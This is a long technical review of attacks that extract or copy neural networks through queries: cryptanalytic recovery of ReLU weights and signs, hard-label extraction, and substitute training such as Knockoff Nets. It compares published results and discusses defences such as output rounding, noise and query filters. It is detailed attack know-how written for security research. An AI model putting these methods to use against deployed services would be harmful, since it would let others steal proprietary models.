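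The largest network took less than an hour to extract. For wide hidden layers, computing time was a bigger obstacle than the number of queries, because in general the attack tried every combination of signs in a layer, as in the two-neuron example. Testing the combinations takes few extra queries, but a layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ of them, which is about a million for 20 neurons and far too many to test for 256.

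### Settling the signs without trying them all

Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed this exponential search in 2023. Their main technique, the *neuron wiggle*, starts from a critical point of a neuron. The copier moves the input slightly in the direction that changes this neuron most, then in the opposite direction. The neuron switches on in one direction and stays off in the other, so the output should usually change more when the neuron is on.

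The other neurons can hide this effect. Suppose a step to the target neuron's active side adds 3 to the output through that neuron and subtracts 2 through all the others. The output then changes by 1 on the active side and by 2 on the other, so the copier picks the wrong sign. If the neuron added 5 instead, the changes would be 3 and 2, and the copier would be right. The researchers therefore repeated the test at 200 critical points per neuron and took a majority vote. At three queries per point, a layer of 256 neurons takes about 154,000 queries, plus those needed to find the points.

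The test network, trained on CIFAR-10, had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million parameters. The wiggle found the correct sign for all but 10 of the 2,048 neurons, and two algebraic methods made no errors on the first two layers and the last one. In total, this took about half an hour on a 256-core computer.

However, this experiment recovered only the signs. The researchers assumed the copier already had every signature from the 2020 attack and didn't run the two steps together.

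They also compared the trained network with an artificial one of similar size, whose random weights made each neuron active about half the time. Finding the critical points for one neuron took about 110 seconds in the trained network and 10 seconds in the artificial one. Some neurons in the trained network were always or almost always off.

### Running the whole attack on trained networks

Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, combined signature and sign recovery in one program. They found that recovering the signatures now took nearly all the time, while finding the signs could be as little as 0.002% of the work in larger models. With their improvements, they extracted a two-hidden-layer MNIST network with 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes.

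Canales-Martínez and colleagues had expected that testing more critical points would correct the few errors in the recovered signs, but Foerster and colleagues found that testing more than about 15 per neuron rarely helped. Instead, they tried both signs for each doubtful neuron and checked which combination allowed them to extract the next layer. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of doubtful neurons, but they never found more than ten.

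They also showed that in a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, one wrong sign in the second layer reduced test accuracy to about 95% of the original's, and 28 wrong signs reduced it to 27%.

Their measurements allow some comparisons between random and trained networks, and between shallow and deep ones. Each row below gives the average resources needed to recover only the second hidden layer. All hidden layers within a network have the same width. The training seed sets the random choices made during training.

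| Training data | Hidden layers | Width | Training seed | Time for signatures | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 64 | 1 | 135 s | 0.9 million |
| MNIST | 2 | 64 | 1 | 4,650 s | 4.9 million |
| MNIST | 2 | 64 | 2 | 496 s | 3.1 million |
| MNIST | 2 | 16 | 2 | 19 s | 0.19 million |
| MNIST | 8 | 16 | 2 | 470 s | 0.53 million |
| MNIST | 3 | 16 | 1 | 1,854 s | 9.7 million |

Extracting the MNIST network took 5 times as many queries and 34 times as long as extracting a network with the same shape and seed trained on random data. Foerster and colleagues attribute this to neurons that rarely switch on in networks trained on real data. They also say the 2020 attack was tested only on networks trained on random data, although that paper's abstract describes its largest one as an MNIST network. The early results may therefore understate how hard it is to extract useful networks.

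Adding six hidden layers after the second made the second layer about 25 times slower to recover and nearly tripled the number of queries. This comparison is fairly well controlled, because that layer was the same size in both networks. But the three-layer network in the last row took 18 times as many queries as the eight-layer one, and its training seed was different. With so few networks, it's hard to separate the effect of depth from ordinary variation between training runs.

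The evidence is stronger that deeper layers within one network are harder to recover. In the three-layer network, the third layer took about 19 hours and 44 million queries, compared with half an hour and 9.7 million for the second. In the eight-layer network, the researchers stopped after 36 hours on the fourth layer, with 6 of its 16 neurons recovered, and recovered none in 36 hours on the eighth layer.

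### How many layers earlier attacks had really recovered

*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) concluded that no earlier method could efficiently recover layers beyond the third, although by 2024 several papers appeared to have extracted networks with four or eight hidden layers. The eight-layer result of Canales-Martínez and colleagues had assumed that the signatures were already known, and Foerster and colleagues had failed at layer four.

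Liu and colleagues found that the older method of recovering signatures fails on deep layers, even with more computing time. Suppose that at some critical point only two neurons are active in the first layer and three in the second. Everything reaching the third layer has passed through those two first-layer neurons, so the copier can vary it in only two independent directions, which isn't enough to solve for three weights. Such a bottleneck becomes more likely as the number of layers grows. In the fourth layer of one MNIST network, only about 6% of critical points gave a system of equations with a unique solution. Liu and colleagues combined the incomplete solutions from pairs of points, which made at least 90% of the points usable.

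The older method also sometimes mistook neurons in deeper layers for neurons in the current layer. Partial signatures from deeper neurons can agree with one another if the same neurons are active in the layers between, but the method assumed these signatures would look random and never agree. Liu and colleagues added several tests to filter out these false neurons.

They then ran the complete attack on three trained networks with eight hidden layers each:

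| Target | Parameters | Queries | Time | Weights recovered | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 8 | 6,793 | 296 million | 1 h 47 min | 99.7% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10, width 8 | 25,178 | 933 million | 19 h 31 min | 99.9% | 73% |
| MNIST, width 16 | 14,481 | incomplete | incomplete | stopped at layer 7 | incomplete |

The first network took about 44,000 queries per parameter, compared with 30 for the 784-128-1 network in 2020. At Google's 2016 minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, copying fewer than 7,000 parameters would have cost about $148,000.

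The percentage of weights recovered is misleading because more than nine-tenths of the weights in these two networks are in the first layer. In the MNIST network of width 8, the attack recovered every weight that affects the output in the first four layers, but only 85% to 93% in each of the last four. "Inputs covered" is the share of random test inputs for which the output doesn't depend on any missing weight. Each coordinate of those inputs was between −1,000 and 1,000, so the share doesn't measure fidelity on photographs.

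Recovering the signatures took 19 million queries for the second layer of this network and 33 million for the seventh. The number rose only moderately, partly because the researchers collected the same number of critical points for each layer. With the number of points fixed, greater depth mainly led to more gaps in the copy.

Some of those gaps would remain however many queries the copier made. If all of a neuron's critical points lie where a neuron in the previous layer is off, the attack can't recover the weight between them, even if that weight matters for other inputs. In a test that attacked each layer separately, doubling the number of critical points raised coverage from 71% to 80% in the network of width 16. Coverage barely changed in the MNIST network of width 8, which had several of these unreachable weights.

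Extracting the CIFAR-10 network took about three times as many queries as extracting the MNIST network with the same hidden layers. The CIFAR-10 network also had four times as many inputs and ten outputs instead of one, so its harder dataset may not be the reason.

Greater width makes parts of the attack easier but the calculations much slower. False neurons from deeper layers almost disappeared in a network with layers of 256 neurons, and the neuron wiggle tends to work better in wide layers because the neurons are easier to tell apart. Liu and colleagues identify the computation required as the main limit for wide networks, and rounding error as the main limit for the complete attack.

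### Extraction from hard labels

All the attacks so far need numerical outputs. A copier who receives only hard labels can't see the slope change at a critical point, because the label is usually the same on both sides.

However, the decision boundary of a ReLU network is flat within each linear region and usually changes direction where it enters another. The copier can find a point on the boundary and follow the boundary from there until it turns. The turning point is a critical point of some neuron, and the copier can recover that neuron's signature from the angles of the flat pieces that meet there.

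*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first attack to extract functionally equivalent ReLU networks in the hard-label setting. The attack needed a polynomial number of queries but exponential computing time. According to *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024), the attack's test networks had at most four neurons in up to two hidden layers.

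Carlini and colleagues developed an extraction method that needs a polynomial number of queries and polynomial time. They report using it to extract a CIFAR-10 network with 935,370 parameters and four hidden layers, three of 256 neurons and one of 64. Liu and colleagues argue that the fourth layer was unusually easy to recover because it was much narrower than the layers before it, which avoided the problems that Liu and colleagues had found. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on four layers of equal width.

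Later attacks have extracted deeper but narrower networks. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports complete extractions of trained networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The copies gave the same label as the target on over 98% of random inputs, and the attack recovered every neuron except dead or nearly dead ones. It still needed many queries to collect enough turning points. *Normal Alignment* (2026) gives another way to find all the signs from hard labels without an exponential search.

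A copy can agree closely with the target's predictions without having the right weights. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) combined weight recovery with training on the target's labels. Without access to the target's real weights, the sign search was less accurate, but the final copy's predictions still agreed closely with the target's.

### What theory rules out

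Several hardness results concern copiers who can't choose their inputs. Blum and Rivest proved in 1993 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a certain network of three neurons could have produced a fixed list of inputs and outputs, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out that extraction probably avoids this barrier because the copier chooses the queries.

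Das and colleagues studied deep networks with random weights and found that learnability falls exponentially with depth when the learner receives only statistical averages over the data. An attacker who can query individual inputs gets much more information, so this result does not limit the attacks above, which look for the exact points where single neurons switch on or off.

Checking that an extracted network matches the original is also hard. Even when the weights of both networks are known, computing or approximating the largest difference between their outputs over all inputs is NP-hard. Researchers therefore usually test functional equivalence on a large sample of inputs, or use the weights to calculate an upper bound on the error.

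### Why most deployed models are still out of reach

The standard attack assumes that the copier can send any numbers as input and see the network's raw output, computed with 64-bit precision. Foerster and colleagues note that the small steps used to find signs typically change the output by about 10⁻⁹. A service that rounded its scores to six decimal places would hide such a change. Rolnick and Körding acknowledge that adding noise to the output also defeats their method. Hard-label attacks don't need precise scores, but they do need precise control over the input. An interface that accepts only ordinary image files, with 256 brightness levels per colour, wouldn't allow that precision.

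The copier usually has to know the size of every layer too. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) tries to remove this condition for ReLU networks, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) tries to do so for convolutional ones. Convolutional networks are a special case of fully connected ones, but treating them that way wastes queries because the copier solves for the same shared weights repeatedly. Rolnick and Körding's method also couldn't handle pooling layers, which combine neighbouring values in an image. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) cites more recent attacks on convolutional networks with max pooling, a common type of pooling.

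The most basic requirement is an activation function with sharp bends, because a smooth one has no critical points. Vision transformers and ConvNeXt both use a smooth function, GELU. Researchers have begun to work on functions other than ReLU. *Normal Alignment* cites an attack by Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues on deep networks with non-linear activations, and Biswas and colleagues studied the leaky ReLU, which still bends but lets a weak signal through when its input is negative. In their largest architecture, they recovered 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer with the leaky ReLU and none with the ordinary ReLU. This fits the idea that switched-off neurons are a large part of why deep layers are hard to recover. But their method had access to the target's gradients, hidden activations and weights, which an ordinary customer would never see.

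These experiments were also limited to small networks. The largest had 1.25 million parameters, while the 16-layer VGG network has over 100 times as many. The researchers recovered only the signs of their largest network, which classified just 52% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly because fully connected networks are poor at recognising photographs.

Work on transformers has started with their components. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) targets a block, used in many transformers, in which one set of values controls how much of another passes through. The attack treats the block in isolation, but a customer querying a complete transformer can reach it only through the surrounding layers.

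## One copying attack against many image architectures

Attacks that solve for exact weights have worked only on small networks, so someone who wants to copy a full-sized image classifier has to train a substitute on its outputs. Knockoff Nets is a common attack of this kind. Several groups have used it against different targets, which makes it easier to compare architectures. But their setups differed, and one of those differences probably explains why vision transformers once looked almost impossible to copy.

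### How the attack works

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz designed the attack in *Knockoff Nets* (2018) for a copier who doesn't know the target's architecture, its training images or what its classes mean. The copier takes a large public collection of photographs, such as the 1.2 million in ImageNet, and sends a random selection to the target, which returns probabilities for each image. The copier then trains a substitute on these images and probabilities, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

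The photographs don't have to show anything the target was built to recognise. A bird classifier given a picture of a bus still spreads its scores over 200 species, and their pattern contains some information about how the classifier responds to shapes and colours.

The four main targets were 34-layer ResNets that had also started from ImageNet weights. These are the results after 60,000 queries with random ImageNet photographs, using substitutes of the same architecture:

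| Target's task | Classes | Classes also in ImageNet | Target accuracy | Substitute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Caltech-256) | 256 | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| Bird species | 200 | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| Indoor scenes | 67 | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% |

The substitute for the bird classifier kept 89% of its target's accuracy, although ImageNet has only two of the 200 bird classes. Using OpenImages, another large photograph collection, instead of ImageNet changed the share of accuracy recovered by at most four percentage points on any target. Orekondy and colleagues measured only task accuracy, so the fidelity of these copies is unknown.

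They also tried choosing queries adaptively, grouping the photographs by subject and drawing more from groups that had earned a high reward, for example because the target gave confident answers. This helped a lot when the pool included the target's own training images. The bird copy then needed 10,000 queries to reach an accuracy that had taken 60,000 random queries. With ImageNet photographs alone, the gains were small, and the eye disease copy became slightly worse.

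Less detailed answers weakened the attack only moderately. With the Caltech-256 target, substitutes trained on hard labels had 76% to 84% of the accuracy of those trained on full scores. Substitutes trained on only the top two scores reached 91%, and rounding every score to two decimal places lowered accuracy by only about 1%.

Orekondy and colleagues tried seven architectures as the substitute when copying a ResNet-34 and a VGG-16. AlexNet made the worst copies, and the much more complex ResNet-101 and DenseNet-161 made the best. The substitute didn't need to belong to the target's family, since ResNet-34 copied VGG-16 about as well as VGG-16 copied ResNet-34. Against a commercial face analysis service, ResNet-34 and ResNet-101 performed similarly, and the queries cost only $30. These tests help in choosing a substitute, but two target architectures are too few to show which targets are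 harder to copy.

### Limits found in a replication

Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, repeated the attack with 100,000 ImageNet photographs and largely confirmed the original results. Their copy of the Caltech-256 model was 72.2% accurate, compared with 74.6% for its target, and their copy of the bird model was 70.9% accurate, compared with 77.2%. Their copy of the eye disease model reached 75% of its target's accuracy, down from 82% in the original paper. They also attacked two new ResNet-34 targets, one trained on traffic signs and one on CIFAR-10, and found both easy to copy.

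Hard labels did more damage than in the original experiments, at least for some targets:

| Target | Classes | Substitute accuracy from probabilities | Substitute accuracy from hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 256 | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Bird species | 200 | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | 59.3% | 54.7% |

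Atli and colleagues attribute the losses to the number of classes, because the scores that a hard label leaves out contain more information when there are more classes. This explanation fits the first two rows, but the number of classes can't be the only cause, because the traffic sign copy lost less than a percentage point with 43 classes while the CIFAR-10 copy lost 17.5 points with ten. Several of the accuracies from probabilities are also well below those in the main replication, such as 71.1% instead of 88.2% for CIFAR-10, so it is safer to compare the two columns only with each other.

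The substitutes' accuracy also depended on the query images. It ranged from 3.9% to 41.9% when the copier sent retina photographs to the other four targets. Even with ImageNet photographs, the CIFAR-10 target rarely predicted "horse" or "deer", and the substitute was worst at recognising those two animals. Unusual queries can also reveal the attack. Atli and colleagues trained a filter that detected at least 93% of the ImageNet queries for every target except Caltech-256, with few false alarms. They point out that the filter would miss a copier who had images from the target's own problem domain.

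### Small targets that were harder to copy

Atli and colleagues then attacked two small networks that had started from random weights, and compared them with the pre-trained ResNet-34s:

| Target | Starting weights | Target accuracy | ResNet-34 substitute | VGG-16 substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 98.1% | 94.8% | 90.1% |
| Traffic signs, 5 layers | random | 91.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
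| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 94.6% | 88.2% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | random | 84.5% | 61.4% | 64.7% |

The shallow networks were much harder to copy than the deep ones, which is evidence against the idea that depth protects a target. Atli and colleagues suggest that the attack works best when target and substitute both build on pre-trained networks. A mismatch between architecture families seems to matter less, because a VGG-16 substitute did only about five points worse than a ResNet-34 substitute against the ResNet-34 targets, and slightly better against the small targets.

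However, each small target differed from its ResNet-34 counterpart in depth, layout, optimiser and accuracy as well as in pre-training. Atli and colleagues also enlarged the CIFAR-10 and traffic sign images from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels for the pre-trained networks, while the small targets appear to have used the original size.

Image size alone can make a large difference to extraction. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Extraction of Deep Learning Models via Side-Channel Attacks on Edge/Endpoint Devices*, mainly studied hardware leaks, but they also ran query-only tests in which the target and substitute took images of different sizes. Suppose the target service shrinks every upload to 32×32 pixels, while the copier trains on 224×224 versions. The copier then attaches the target's label for a blurred image to a sharp one, and if the blur changed that label, the substitute learns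 the wrong one.

All the networks in the next table are ResNet-50s. It gives the share of the target's accuracy that the substitute recovered on Caltech-256 after 60,000 ImageNet queries, when the copier doesn't know the target's image size:

| Target's image size | Substitute at 32 | Substitute at 64 | Substitute at 128 | Substitute at 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 96% | 97% | 61% | 28% |
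| 64×64 | 48% | 99% | 96% | 72% |
| 128×128 | 43% | 75% | 99% | 97% |
| 224×224 | 39% | 75% | 92% | 100% |

With the same architecture and number of queries, recovery ranged from 28% to 100%. Across all the datasets, matching the target's image size gave the best copy in 44 of 48 comparisons. Sometimes 30,000 queries at the right size produced a better copy than 90,000 at the wrong one. Some of the difficulty with the small targets in the replication may therefore have come from a mismatch in image size. The mismatch can't account for all the differences between architectures, but a study that compares architectures needs to control for image size.

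Lee and colleagues also varied the size of the networks while keeping the image size fixed. They used 28-layer WideResNets, which are ResNets with extra channels, trained on CIFAR-100, and allowed 20,000 queries. Against the narrowest target, the narrowest substitute recovered 43% of the target's accuracy and one ten times as wide recovered 57%. Against the widest target, the same two substitutes recovered 26% and 39%. The wider substitute did better against both targets, just as Orekondy and colleagues had found that more complex substitutes did better.

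The target's width also mattered. The widest substitute classified about 39% of test images correctly after copying the narrowest target and about 31% after copying the widest, even though the widest target was the better classifier. This is some evidence that larger targets within a family are harder to copy, but targets five and ten times as wide as the narrowest gave almost identical results. In a second test, with VGG-16 and VGG-19 targets, a ResNet-101 substitute always did at least as well as a substitute with the target's own architecture.

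### PINCH and the low scores of newer architectures

In *PINCH*, Hackett, Trawicki and colleagues (2022) made the largest comparison of target architectures. They built a system that runs extraction attacks automatically and applied it to 92 targets with 21 architectures. Some of the attacks inferred a network's architecture from hardware activity instead of copying its outputs. *PINCH* used Knockoff Nets on 16 of the architectures.

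The targets started from ImageNet weights, and Hackett and colleagues retrained them for MNIST or CIFAR-100 where necessary. For ImageNet, they used a subset with 80,000 training images. In this version of the attack, the copier's queries came from the same dataset as the target's training images instead of from unrelated photographs. All images were 224×224 pixels, which avoided size mismatches.

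They measured dataset complexity with the *cumulative spectral gradient*. This method reduces each image to a small set of features and estimates from random samples how much the classes overlap. A higher value means that the classes are harder to separate. The main settings and the results for DenseNet-161, the easiest target to copy, were:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
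| Classes | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cumulative spectral gradient | 7.54 | 79.67 | 648.99 |
| Queries | 10,000 | 50,000 | 80,000 |
| Average queries per class | 1,000 | 500 | 80 |
| Passes through the data in training the substitute | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| DenseNet-161 fidelity | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

Older convolutional networks such as AlexNet, VGG-16 and DenseNet-161 had the highest fidelity. ConvNeXt Small and RegNetY-400MF, a small convolutional network from 2020, had lower fidelity, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 had the lowest, between 0.0 and 0.18. Depth had little effect within a family. Hackett and colleagues found only small differences in fidelity among DenseNets with 121, 161 and 169 layers, VGGs with 11, 13 and 16, and ResNets with 18, 34 and 50.

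The researchers concluded that complex architectures can make extraction harder, because copying them takes more queries and more training. But the sizes of the networks don't fit this explanation well. VGG-16 was one of the easier targets, even though it has 138 million parameters and needs 15.5 billion multiply-add operations per image, both more than ViT-B/16 (87 million parameters and 11.3 billion operations). RegNetY-400MF was one of the harder targets, with only 4.3 million parameters.

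The effect of the dataset is also difficult to isolate. Fidelity fell as the spectral gradient rose, but the number of classes, the query budget and the length of training changed too. Three datasets are too few to show which of these mattered most. The gradient is also the same for every target trained on a given dataset, so it can't explain why DenseNet-161 and ViT-B/16 gave such different results on the same images.

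In another experiment with a fixed budget of 80,000 queries, increasing the number of ImageNet classes from 10 to 1,000 reduced DenseNet-161's fidelity from 0.41 to 0.29. The larger task was harder, but the copier also had an average of only 80 queries per class instead of 8,000. The ten-class fidelity was surprisingly low for a fairly easy task, only about four times the 0.10 expected from guessing. The 1,000-class fidelity is much more impressive, since guessing would give about 0.001. This suggests that something other than the difficulty of the task limited the substitutes' fidelity.

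A poor copy can still be useful to an attacker. In a separate test, Hackett and colleagues copied two small networks, one for digits and one for the faces of ten celebrities, and used the copies to reconstruct typical images of each class. Outlines of digits appeared after only 500 queries, and rough faces appeared after 10,000.

### Did the transformers resist, or did their copies fail to learn?

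In the original attack, Orekondy and colleagues started with a substitute that had ImageNet weights, but Hackett and colleagues describe the substitute in PINCH as an untrained model with the target's architecture. Each new target architecture therefore came with a new substitute architecture, which had to learn to recognize images from the target's outputs alone.

Fidelity might then be low because a transformer's answers contain less information that a copier can use, or because an untrained transformer learns badly from 10,000 to 80,000 images, whoever labels them. In the second case, using a transformer would not protect its owner, because a copier could choose a substitute with a different architecture.

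The MNIST results are strong evidence for the second explanation. Suppose a DenseNet-161 target and a ViT-B/16 target each label 98% of the digits correctly, which isn't difficult on MNIST. They can disagree on at most 4% of the images, so a copier would get nearly the same 10,000 labels from either one. If both targets are confident in their answers, their probability outputs will be similar too. Yet the DenseNet-161 copy reached a fidelity of 0.95, while the transformer copy reached at most 0.18, and giving the same digit for every image would score about 0.10. The targets' answers are too similar to explain this gap, so it must come mainly from how the substitutes learned. This argument would fail if retraining had ruined the transformer target, but then the low fidelity wouldn't be evidence about working transformers either.

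An untrained transformer is likely to struggle here. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that vision transformers need much more training data than convolutional networks. Hackett and colleagues also trained every architecture with the same learning rate, 0.01, and in batches of ten images, which may suit some architectures and not others. Copies of ConvNeXt Small, which normally gets the same long training as transformers, also had low fidelity.

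The convolutional networks also seem to have been poorly trained. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 target had an accuracy of 54%, lower than AlexNet's 59%, although ResNets are normally the better classifiers. Their copies had accuracies of 45% and 48%, respectively. These results don't prove that the transformer's low fidelity came entirely from the substitute. To test that, researchers would have to attack all the PINCH targets with the same well-trained substitute.

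### Transformer targets and pre-trained substitutes

In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2025) ran a very similar test on other datasets. They attacked four ResNets and three vision transformers, using a pre-trained ViT-L/16, the largest of the three transformers, as the substitute. The attacker sent 5,000 random ImageNet photographs and received only hard labels. In the first experiment, they trained only the last layer of each pre-trained target for its new task, and they trained the substitute in the same way.

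With these settings, transformers were usually easier to copy than ResNets. On CIFAR-10, fidelity was 94.28% for a ViT-L/16 target and 73.20% for a ResNet-18. In a separate test where each substitute had the same architecture and pre-trained weights as its target, ViT-B/16 reached 81% on CIFAR-10, 51% on indoor scenes and 61% on Caltech-256. It had reached at most 18% in PINCH, even though PINCH allowed 2 to 16 times as many queries and took its query images from the target's own dataset. The datasets differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they show that ViT-B/16 targets aren't always hard to copy.

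The result doesn't show that transformers are inherently easy to copy either, because a target with only a new last layer is mostly a public model. In a ViT-L/16 trained for CIFAR-10, that layer has 1,024 weights and one constant for each of ten classes, or 10,250 numbers, while the whole network has about 303 million. A copier who starts from the same public weights only has to learn those 10,250 numbers. Raj and Varma similarly explain that the target and the substitute share the features they learned in pre-training.

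When they trained all the layers of the targets instead, the advantage of attacking transformers became smaller or disappeared. This table shows fidelity for both versions of five targets, with the same ViT-L/16 substitute:

| Target | CIFAR-10, last layer | CIFAR-10, all layers | Indoor scenes, last layer | Indoor scenes, all layers | Caltech-256, last layer | Caltech-256, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
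| ResNet-34 | 77.9% | 94.0% | 39.6% | 41.4% | 52.4% | 52.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 71.6% | 93.8% | 44.7% | 48.3% | 44.8% | 60.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 75.4% | 93.1% | 36.7% | 49.5% | 56.8% | 61.7% |
| ViT-S/16 | 82.3% | 94.0% | 49.7% | 56.0% | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.1% | 91.1% | 46.8% | 54.0% | 54.7% | 57.0% |

On CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 went from the easiest of these targets to the hardest, though only by two or three points. On Caltech-256, it became harder to copy than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Both transformers remained easier to copy than the ResNets on indoor scenes.

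Much of the change on CIFAR-10 may come from the targets' accuracy. With only the last layer trained, the ResNets were 80% to 85% accurate. The copy of ResNet-18 was a better classifier than its target, and each of the target's mistakes that it didn't repeat reduced its fidelity. Training all the layers raised the accuracy of the ResNets and the two smaller transformers to between 96.5% and 98.4%, which left much less room for disagreement.

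The two groups also differed in pre-training. The ResNets were pre-trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million standard training images, and the three main transformers on a larger version with 14 million. An additional target, a ViT-B/16, was pre-trained on only the smaller set, using DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. When target and substitute shared an architecture, fidelity on indoor scenes was 58% for this ViT and 40% to 45% for the ResNets. Fidelity was also higher for the ViT on the other two datasets. The larger image collection therefore doesn't fully explain the difference between the groups, but the training method also differed, and a controlled test would have to keep it fixed.

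The ranking of the targets also depends on which substitute model the copier trains. Raj and Varma found that, on some datasets, a ResNet-34 substitute copied the smaller ResNets about as well as a transformer substitute did, and sometimes better. But against a ViT-B/16 target for indoor scenes, the ResNet-34 reached only 25% fidelity, compared with 47% for the ViT-L/16 substitute. Testing with only the ResNet-34 would make this target look much safer than it is.

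## Whether harder datasets make a model harder to copy or only harder to learn

In PINCH, fidelity fell from MNIST to CIFAR-100 to ImageNet, but other settings changed along with the dataset. Even if only the dataset had changed, the copies might have been worse only because the harder datasets are harder to learn, whatever the source of the labels. To conclude that the target itself is harder to copy, a researcher would have to show that the substitute does worse than the dataset's difficulty predicts.

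### Twenty targets on four datasets

*ML-DOCTOR* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021) tested extraction and three other attacks on every combination of five architectures and four image datasets, running each experiment ten times. The architectures were AlexNet, ResNet-18, VGG-19, Xception and a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers.

They shrank all the images to 32×32 pixels and split each dataset into four equal parts. They used one part to train the target and another to test it. The copier's queries came from a third part, so they were original data that the target had not been trained on. The target returned probabilities, and the substitute always had the same architecture as the target.

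These are the results for the small network. The last column gives the accuracy of *membership inference*, an attack meant to determine whether an image was in the target's training set. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Dataset | Classes | Queries | Target accuracy | Fidelity | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 17,500 | 90% | 93% | 56% |
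| UTKFace (faces, by race) | 4 | 5,503 | 82% | 91% | 63% |
| CelebA (faces, by make-up and expression) | 8 | 50,650 | 71% | 80% | 65% |
| STL10 (animals and vehicles) | 10 | 3,250 | 52% | 66% | 77% |

Liu and colleagues concluded that extraction works less well on more complex datasets. With ResNet-18, for example, fidelity was 92.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 52.4% on STL10. They saw no clear relation between extraction's success and the complexity of the architecture. Fidelity on Fashion-MNIST was about 93% for the small network, VGG-19 and ResNet-18, but on STL10 it was 66%, 59% and 52%, respectively. The larger targets also came with larger substitutes, trained on only 3,250 images, so the substitutes may be responsible for the lower fidelity of the larger networks on STL10.

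The researchers ranked the datasets' complexity by description instead of measuring it, with greyscale pictures of clothing as the simplest and STL10's varied objects as the most complex. They placed CelebA above UTKFace because it has about ten times as many images. This is an odd reason, since more training images usually make a task easier to learn.

The query budgets also differed, because each was a quarter of its dataset. The STL10 copier had less than a fifth as many queries as the Fashion-MNIST copier, which probably explains some of the difference in fidelity. Query budget can't explain every difference, because the CelebA copier had nine times as many queries as the UTKFace copier and produced a less faithful copy.

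### Targets that memorise their training images

A network *overfits* when it learns details of its training images that don't help with new ones. Liu and colleagues measured overfitting as training accuracy minus test accuracy, and found that the more a target network overfitted, the harder it was to copy. They suggest that an overfitted target has memorised images the copier doesn't have.

However, all 20 targets had a training accuracy of 100%, so this measure of overfitting equals the target's error rate on test images. The five targets trained on STL10, which the researchers had ranked as the most complex dataset, had the highest error rates, with test accuracies of 52% to 59%. The comparison therefore can't show whether complexity, overfitting or low accuracy made these targets harder to copy.

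The same problem affects another of the paper's main findings, a correlation of −0.821 between extraction success and membership inference success. Membership inference works best on overfitted targets, because they tend to be more confident about images they have memorised. But targets trained on the same dataset tend to have similar results, so the correlation may mostly reflect differences between four datasets.

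A better test changed how long the target trained but kept the images and architectures the same, so dataset complexity can't explain the results. On UTKFace and CelebA, Liu and colleagues found that extraction became less successful as training increased from 10 to 100 passes through the data, while membership inference became more successful. Both changed little after that. Overfitting is a plausible cause, although a briefly trained network may also compute a simpler function.

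They also trained the small network with *DP-SGD*, a method that limits how much any single image can change the network and adds random noise at each step. This makes it hard for the network to memorise particular images. Membership inference by a copier with only query access fell to about 50% on all four datasets, no better than guessing. The effect on extraction was much less uniform:

| Dataset | Target accuracy, ordinary training | Target accuracy, DP-SGD | Fidelity, ordinary training | Fidelity, DP-SGD |
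|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.3% | 83.0% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| UTKFace | 81.8% | 69.8% | 90.7% | 84.5% |
| CelebA | 70.6% | 65.4% | 80.3% | 90.3% |
| STL10 | 51.6% | 34.7% | 66.3% | 50.1% |

DP-SGD made the CelebA target a worse classifier but much easier to copy, which fits the idea that memorisation had made copying harder. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, though, because DP-SGD should then have made the four datasets about equally easy to copy, and fidelity still ranged from 50% to 93%. The two datasets with the most queries now had the highest fidelity, so the size of the query set may account for much of the remaining difference. DP-SGD also badly damaged the STL10 target, so the low fidelity on that dataset is weak evidence about ordinary networks.

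### Copying a network with random noise

If some datasets produce targets that are easier to copy, the success of a standard attack might measure dataset complexity. Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, proposed such a measure after discovering by chance that they could copy a digit classifier without any pictures of digits.

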